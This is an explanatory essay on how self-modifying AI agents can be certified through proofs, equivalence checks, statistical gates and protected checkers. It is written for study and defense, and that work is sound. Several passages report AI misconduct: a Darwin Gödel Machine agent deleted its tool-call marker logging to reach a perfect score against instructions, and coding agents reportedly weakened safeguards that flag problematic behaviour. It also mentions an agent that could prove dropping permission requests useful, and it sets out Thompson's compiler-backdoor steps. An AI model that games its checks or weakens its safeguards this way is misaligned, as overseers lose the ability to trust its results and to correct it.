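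Agents already do a good deal of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of research tasks that the company's coding agents finish without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, that share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign.

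The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. This kind of code is well suited to equivalence checking, so a checker could help agents with work they still often fail to finish alone.

### The Gödel machine and its proof of usefulness

Researchers proposed requiring a proof before a system changes itself long before language models could write code. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It works as follows:

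1. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, what people know about its environment, and a utility function u, such as the total reward it can expect over its remaining lifetime.
2. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with possible proofs about them.
3. It looks for a proof that u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep searching).
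4. When it finds one, it runs the rewrite.

The utility of continuing to search includes every better rewrite the program might find later. So if the program proves that switching now has higher utility, switching is better than waiting, provided the axioms are consistent. The program doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. Schmidhuber notes that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the moment the change takes.

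This theorem is about usefulness, not preserving behavior. Suppose the utility function counts only how many tasks an agent finishes. The agent could then prove that it's useful to stop asking people for permission, because waiting takes time. An equivalence checker would reject that rewrite if requests for permission count as observable behavior. But it would accept a rewrite that makes the agent ten times slower, which a Gödel machine would normally have no reason to adopt.

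Some useful rewrites can't be proved useful. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a Gödel machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power. For current AI systems, the more immediate problem is that nobody knows how to write the axioms such proofs would need. Giving a coding agent a new testing tool might help it or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained, and no known theory predicts which will happen.

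### Tests in place of proofs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with benchmark tests. Its system starts with a simple coding agent, a Python program built around a language model whose weights never change. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The new version joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. The system is more likely to pick agents with better scores, but it keeps weaker ones too because later improvements may build on them.

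After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. One improvement let the agent replace specific text instead of overwriting a whole file, and another let it make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The agents used a model from 2024, so the scores are far below what current systems achieve. The improvements also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of tasks with the original agent and 59.5% with the improved one.

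An equivalence checker would have rejected these improvements, since the new agents solved tasks that the old ones couldn't. But it could have caught a failure in a separate experiment, which aimed to stop the model from writing out imaginary tool calls and results instead of using the tools. The agent's code logged special markers whenever it really used a tool, and the scoring program treated markers in the model's own text as a sign of a fake call. One version earned a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them and the model still invented tool calls. Requiring a proof that the logging stayed the same would have blocked this edit.

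Later systems made more of the process editable or changed how they choose agents. *Hyperagents*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes agents that can also rewrite the procedure they use to improve themselves. Their scores on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the earlier system's. They also improved outside programming. Their score for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0% to 71%, although the first agent scored zero only because it answered in the wrong format. People still set the evaluation in advance, and in the main experiments they also set the rule for choosing which agents to develop further.

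The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this score would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. But the system only estimates this value from tests, so the theorem doesn't give it the original Gödel machine's guarantee.

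### Telling an improvement from luck

Test scores vary by chance, so a system that keeps every version with a higher score will keep some that are no better. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) measured how often this happens when agents rewrite their instructions, memory, tools and workflows. On average, 45.59% of the updates accepted this way were no improvement.

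Their method, TRUST, requires stronger evidence, which it accumulates through a series of bets. In a simple case, the old and new versions try the same tasks, and the gate starts with a stake of 1. If it bets half its stake each time, a task that only the new version solves multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a task that only the old version solves multiplies it by 0.5. The gate accepts the update if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row would be enough, since 1.5^8 is about 25.6. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

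TRUST adjusts the threshold between updates to limit the expected share of bad updates among those it accepts. It reduced the measured share to 2.78% and still produced the largest average gain of the methods compared. The guarantee assumes a limit on how much scores rise merely because the system reuses the same test tasks. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) raises a related problem. If an agent can keep enlarging the range of versions it can reach, a higher validation score isn't enough unless that range stays limited relative to the amount of test data.

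TRUST builds on *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the Gödel machine's proof with a "statistical certificate". This certifies that the average score probably rose, so it's much weaker than a certificate of refinement. An update could pass while breaking a rare case that matters more than all the others.

### Two hundred rewrites in a row

A system that keeps rewriting itself needs guarantees that survive many changes. Exact refinement does, because it is transitive. After 200 rewrites, the last version is as faithful to the original as the first rewrite was, but only if every precondition still holds. Two rewrites can each be correct and still fail together. Suppose a function f computes x × 2 / 2 on 8-bit numbers that wrap, so it returns x below 128 and x − 128 from 128 upward. The only code that calls it is

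```
if (x < 128) return f(x);
else return x - 128;
```

One agent changes f to return x, with the precondition that x is below 128, which the calling code meets. Meanwhile, another agent sees that the original f already subtracts 128 from large numbers, so it replaces the calling code with `return f(x)`. Each change is correct if the other part stays unchanged.

| Version | Result for x = 100 | Result for x = 200 |
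|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 72 |
| Only f rewritten | 100 | 72 |
| Only the calling code rewritten | 100 | 72 |
| Both rewritten | 100 | 200 |

The remedy is to check each rewrite against the current version of the whole program and to recheck the preconditions that earlier certificates depend on. Either check is easy to miss when hundreds of agents work in parallel.

Approximate guarantees get weaker with each rewrite. If each of 200 rewrites may give wrong results on 0.1% of inputs, the last version could be wrong on 200 × 0.1% = 20% of inputs in the worst case, where every rewrite fails on different ones. If the errors are independent, it would be wrong on 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. To limit the worst case to 1%, each rewrite could be wrong on at most 0.005% of inputs.

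A team that doesn't know how many rewrites will follow can use a shrinking allowance. With a total budget of 1%, it might allow 0.5% for the first rewrite, 0.25% for the next, and so on. The sum never exceeds 1%, but the tenth rewrite gets only about 0.001%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that divides up the risk of accepting a bad edit in a similar way. Because later edits need much more evidence, the system may reject real improvements.

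### When the system can change the checker

All these guarantees depend on the checker, which is also software that an AI might rewrite. Ken Thompson explained the danger in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, which describes how to hide a backdoor in a compiler:

1. Change the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
2. Change it again so that it adds both of these changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
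3. Compile the altered compiler once, then delete both changes from its source code.

Anyone who reads the source code of the compiler or the login program will now find nothing wrong. But the compiler's binary still contains the attack and inserts it into every new version of the compiler that it builds.

An equivalence check between the login program's source code and its binary would catch the backdoor, because the binary accepts a password that the source code rejects. If the same compiler also built the checker, though, Thompson's method could make the checker approve the altered program. David Wheeler developed a defense in which a second, independent compiler builds a new compiler from the suspect compiler's source code. The new compiler then compiles the same source code again. If the build process is deterministic and nobody has tampered with it, the result should match the suspect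 compiler's binary exactly. The defense is much weaker if one AI has written or modified both compilers.

AI agents have already interfered with the systems that check them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes.

The simplest protection is to keep the checker where the AI can't edit it. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that may rewrite its tools and its proof search method, while Lean and a fixed program that the agent can't edit check whether each proof is valid. *Infinity Machine* (2026) presents a research agent whose fixed core rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte. Even so, two of the grading programs written by the human operator were exploitable for a full iteration before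 they were repaired, so people need to be able to fix a checker that the AI can't edit.

### Checkers that verify their replacements

A permanently fixed checker may become too slow, and researchers have found ways to replace one safely. Milawa, which Jared Davis built as a self-verifying theorem prover, starts with a simple proof checker that accepts only small steps. A user can install a faster one that accepts larger steps, but must first prove, with the current checker, that

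if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then the original checker accepts some proof of φ.

The new checker can save time, but it can accept only statements that the old one could eventually have accepted. This is refinement again, applied to the statements a checker accepts instead of to a program's behavior.

The chain still depends on the first checker, since a faulty one might approve a bad replacement. Davis and Magnus Myreen therefore used a separate proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's original 2,000-line checker never accepts a false statement. Their proof also covers the machine code of the Lisp system that runs Milawa. CakeML's developers likewise used HOL4 when they had their compiler compile itself. In both cases, trust in the system depends partly on an outside tool.

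### The Löbian obstacle

A system that relies only on its own proofs runs into a mathematical limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can build successors that keep its important properties, such as its goals. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that the question is how the original agent can trust its successors.

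Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict every action the successor will take, so it needs a general argument that the successor will act only when T proves an action safe, and that anything T proves safe really is safe.

The agent can't prove the last step from T. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, states that for any statement φ,

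if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true," then T proves φ.

Let φ be the statement "deleting all the backups is safe." If the agent could prove from T that φ is true if T proves it, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove φ, even if deleting the backups would be a disaster. An agent that could prove the same thing about the corresponding statement for every action would conclude that every action is safe.

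The agent can give its successor weaker axioms that T proves reliable, but the next successor then needs even weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored several partial solutions. The obstacle applies to agents that insist on logical proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which some of these agents tile.

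A fixed outside checker avoids the problem because the AI never has to prove that T is reliable. People make that judgment, as they do when they trust Lean, and every version of the system uses the same axioms. An equivalence proof also avoids the problem, because a successor that provably takes the same actions as the original agent is exactly as safe, and the proof doesn't need to show why the original was safe. The drawback is that the system can't adopt new axioms or a new way of making decisions without human approval.

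### Comparing neural networks

A model's weights are the hardest part to certify. People retrain a network to change its behavior, but they also compress networks and hope that the behavior changes little. *Pruning* removes some of the weights, and *quantization* stores them with fewer digits. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) gives devices with little memory or power as a reason for compressing networks.

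Exact equality is usually too much to ask, so researchers use weaker definitions. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, discuss two of them. For networks f₁ and f₂ and a set X of allowed inputs:

- *ε-equivalence* means that ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X, so the outputs never differ by ε or more.
- *Top-1 equivalence* means that both networks give their highest score to the same class for every x in X.

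The best methods follow the difference between the networks through each layer instead of analyzing each network separately. Suppose each network has a single neuron, which outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron's input is x in the original network and 0.98x in the compressed one, with x between −1 and 1. Analyzing the networks separately shows only that their outputs range from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 0.98, which would allow a difference of as much as 1. But the inputs differ by 0.02x, which is at most 0.02, and replacing negative values with 0 can't increase the difference. The networks are therefore equivalent for any ε above 0.02.

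With this method, the tool VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast as a leading general-purpose verifier on pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN. But checking equivalence under either definition is coNP-complete for networks made of such neurons, so all known algorithms take exponential time on the hardest examples.

The networks in this research are tiny by current standards. A common test set for aircraft collision avoidance uses networks with 300 neurons each, and even the larger examples usually have only thousands. Large language models have billions of weights or more, and they use operations, such as attention, that are harder to bound than the simple neuron above.

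Larger tools wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the claim that the two networks are equivalent is often false. For example, if a network approves a loan when a score is above 0.500 and quantization moves the limit to 0.501, every applicant with a score between the two gets a different answer. The networks therefore aren't top-1 equivalent, however small the change. The same happens with almost any change to the weights if the allowed inputs include a boundary between classes. Language models have the same problem, since even rounding differences can change their answers.

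Teuber and colleagues therefore propose requiring the same answer only where the original network is confident. This guarantee is sensible for a compressed classifier, and VeryDiff certified over four times as many test cases under this definition as the general-purpose verifier did. But it doesn't cover uncertain inputs, and a network can be confidently wrong. For a large model, a company can realistically prove properties of the code that runs the weights, but has to rely on tests to judge the effect of new weights.

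### Proofs as a basis for AI safety

Some researchers want proofs of much more than preserved behavior. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that powerful AI should run only with a machine-checked proof that it meets human requirements. Their central argument is that finding a proof may take great intelligence but checking one doesn't, so people could let an untrusted AI write both a program and its proof. Even a superhuman AI couldn't produce a valid proof of a false statement. They also suggest hardware that refuses to run programs without the required proof.

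David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader family of proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Each has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of serious harm, so the world model doesn't need to predict everything exactly.

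Andrew Dickson objects to such plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model behind it. The threats people worry about most, such as an AI helping to design a dangerous virus, involve biology and human behavior that nobody can model in enough detail. Even a good model would need precise measurements of the AI's situation. Dickson also doubts that AI will improve such models in time, and points out that people would have to keep inspecting the physical equipment to know that a proof still applied.

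Supporters reply that engineers can prove properties of components and combine the results instead of modeling everything at once, and that each proof needs to be found only once. Computers took seven and a half hours to prove that one circuit for dividing numbers was correct, for example, and everyone who uses that design can rely on the result. But chip design also supports Dickson, because even with proofs of the parts, companies still test complete chips with large numbers of random simulations.

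Progress since 2024 has strengthened the case for proofs about software. Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries show that AI can now do work that was too laborious for people. These proofs don't answer Dickson's main objection, because they concern a mathematical model of a processor, not a virus or a power grid.

That objection is much weaker against certificates for code rewrites, because both programs are already symbols and the old one defines acceptable behavior. But a company can't use those certificates to show that the original system was safe. If it has good reasons to trust one version, equivalence proofs can extend that trust to faster kernels and new compilers, but a new training method or new weights would need new evidence.
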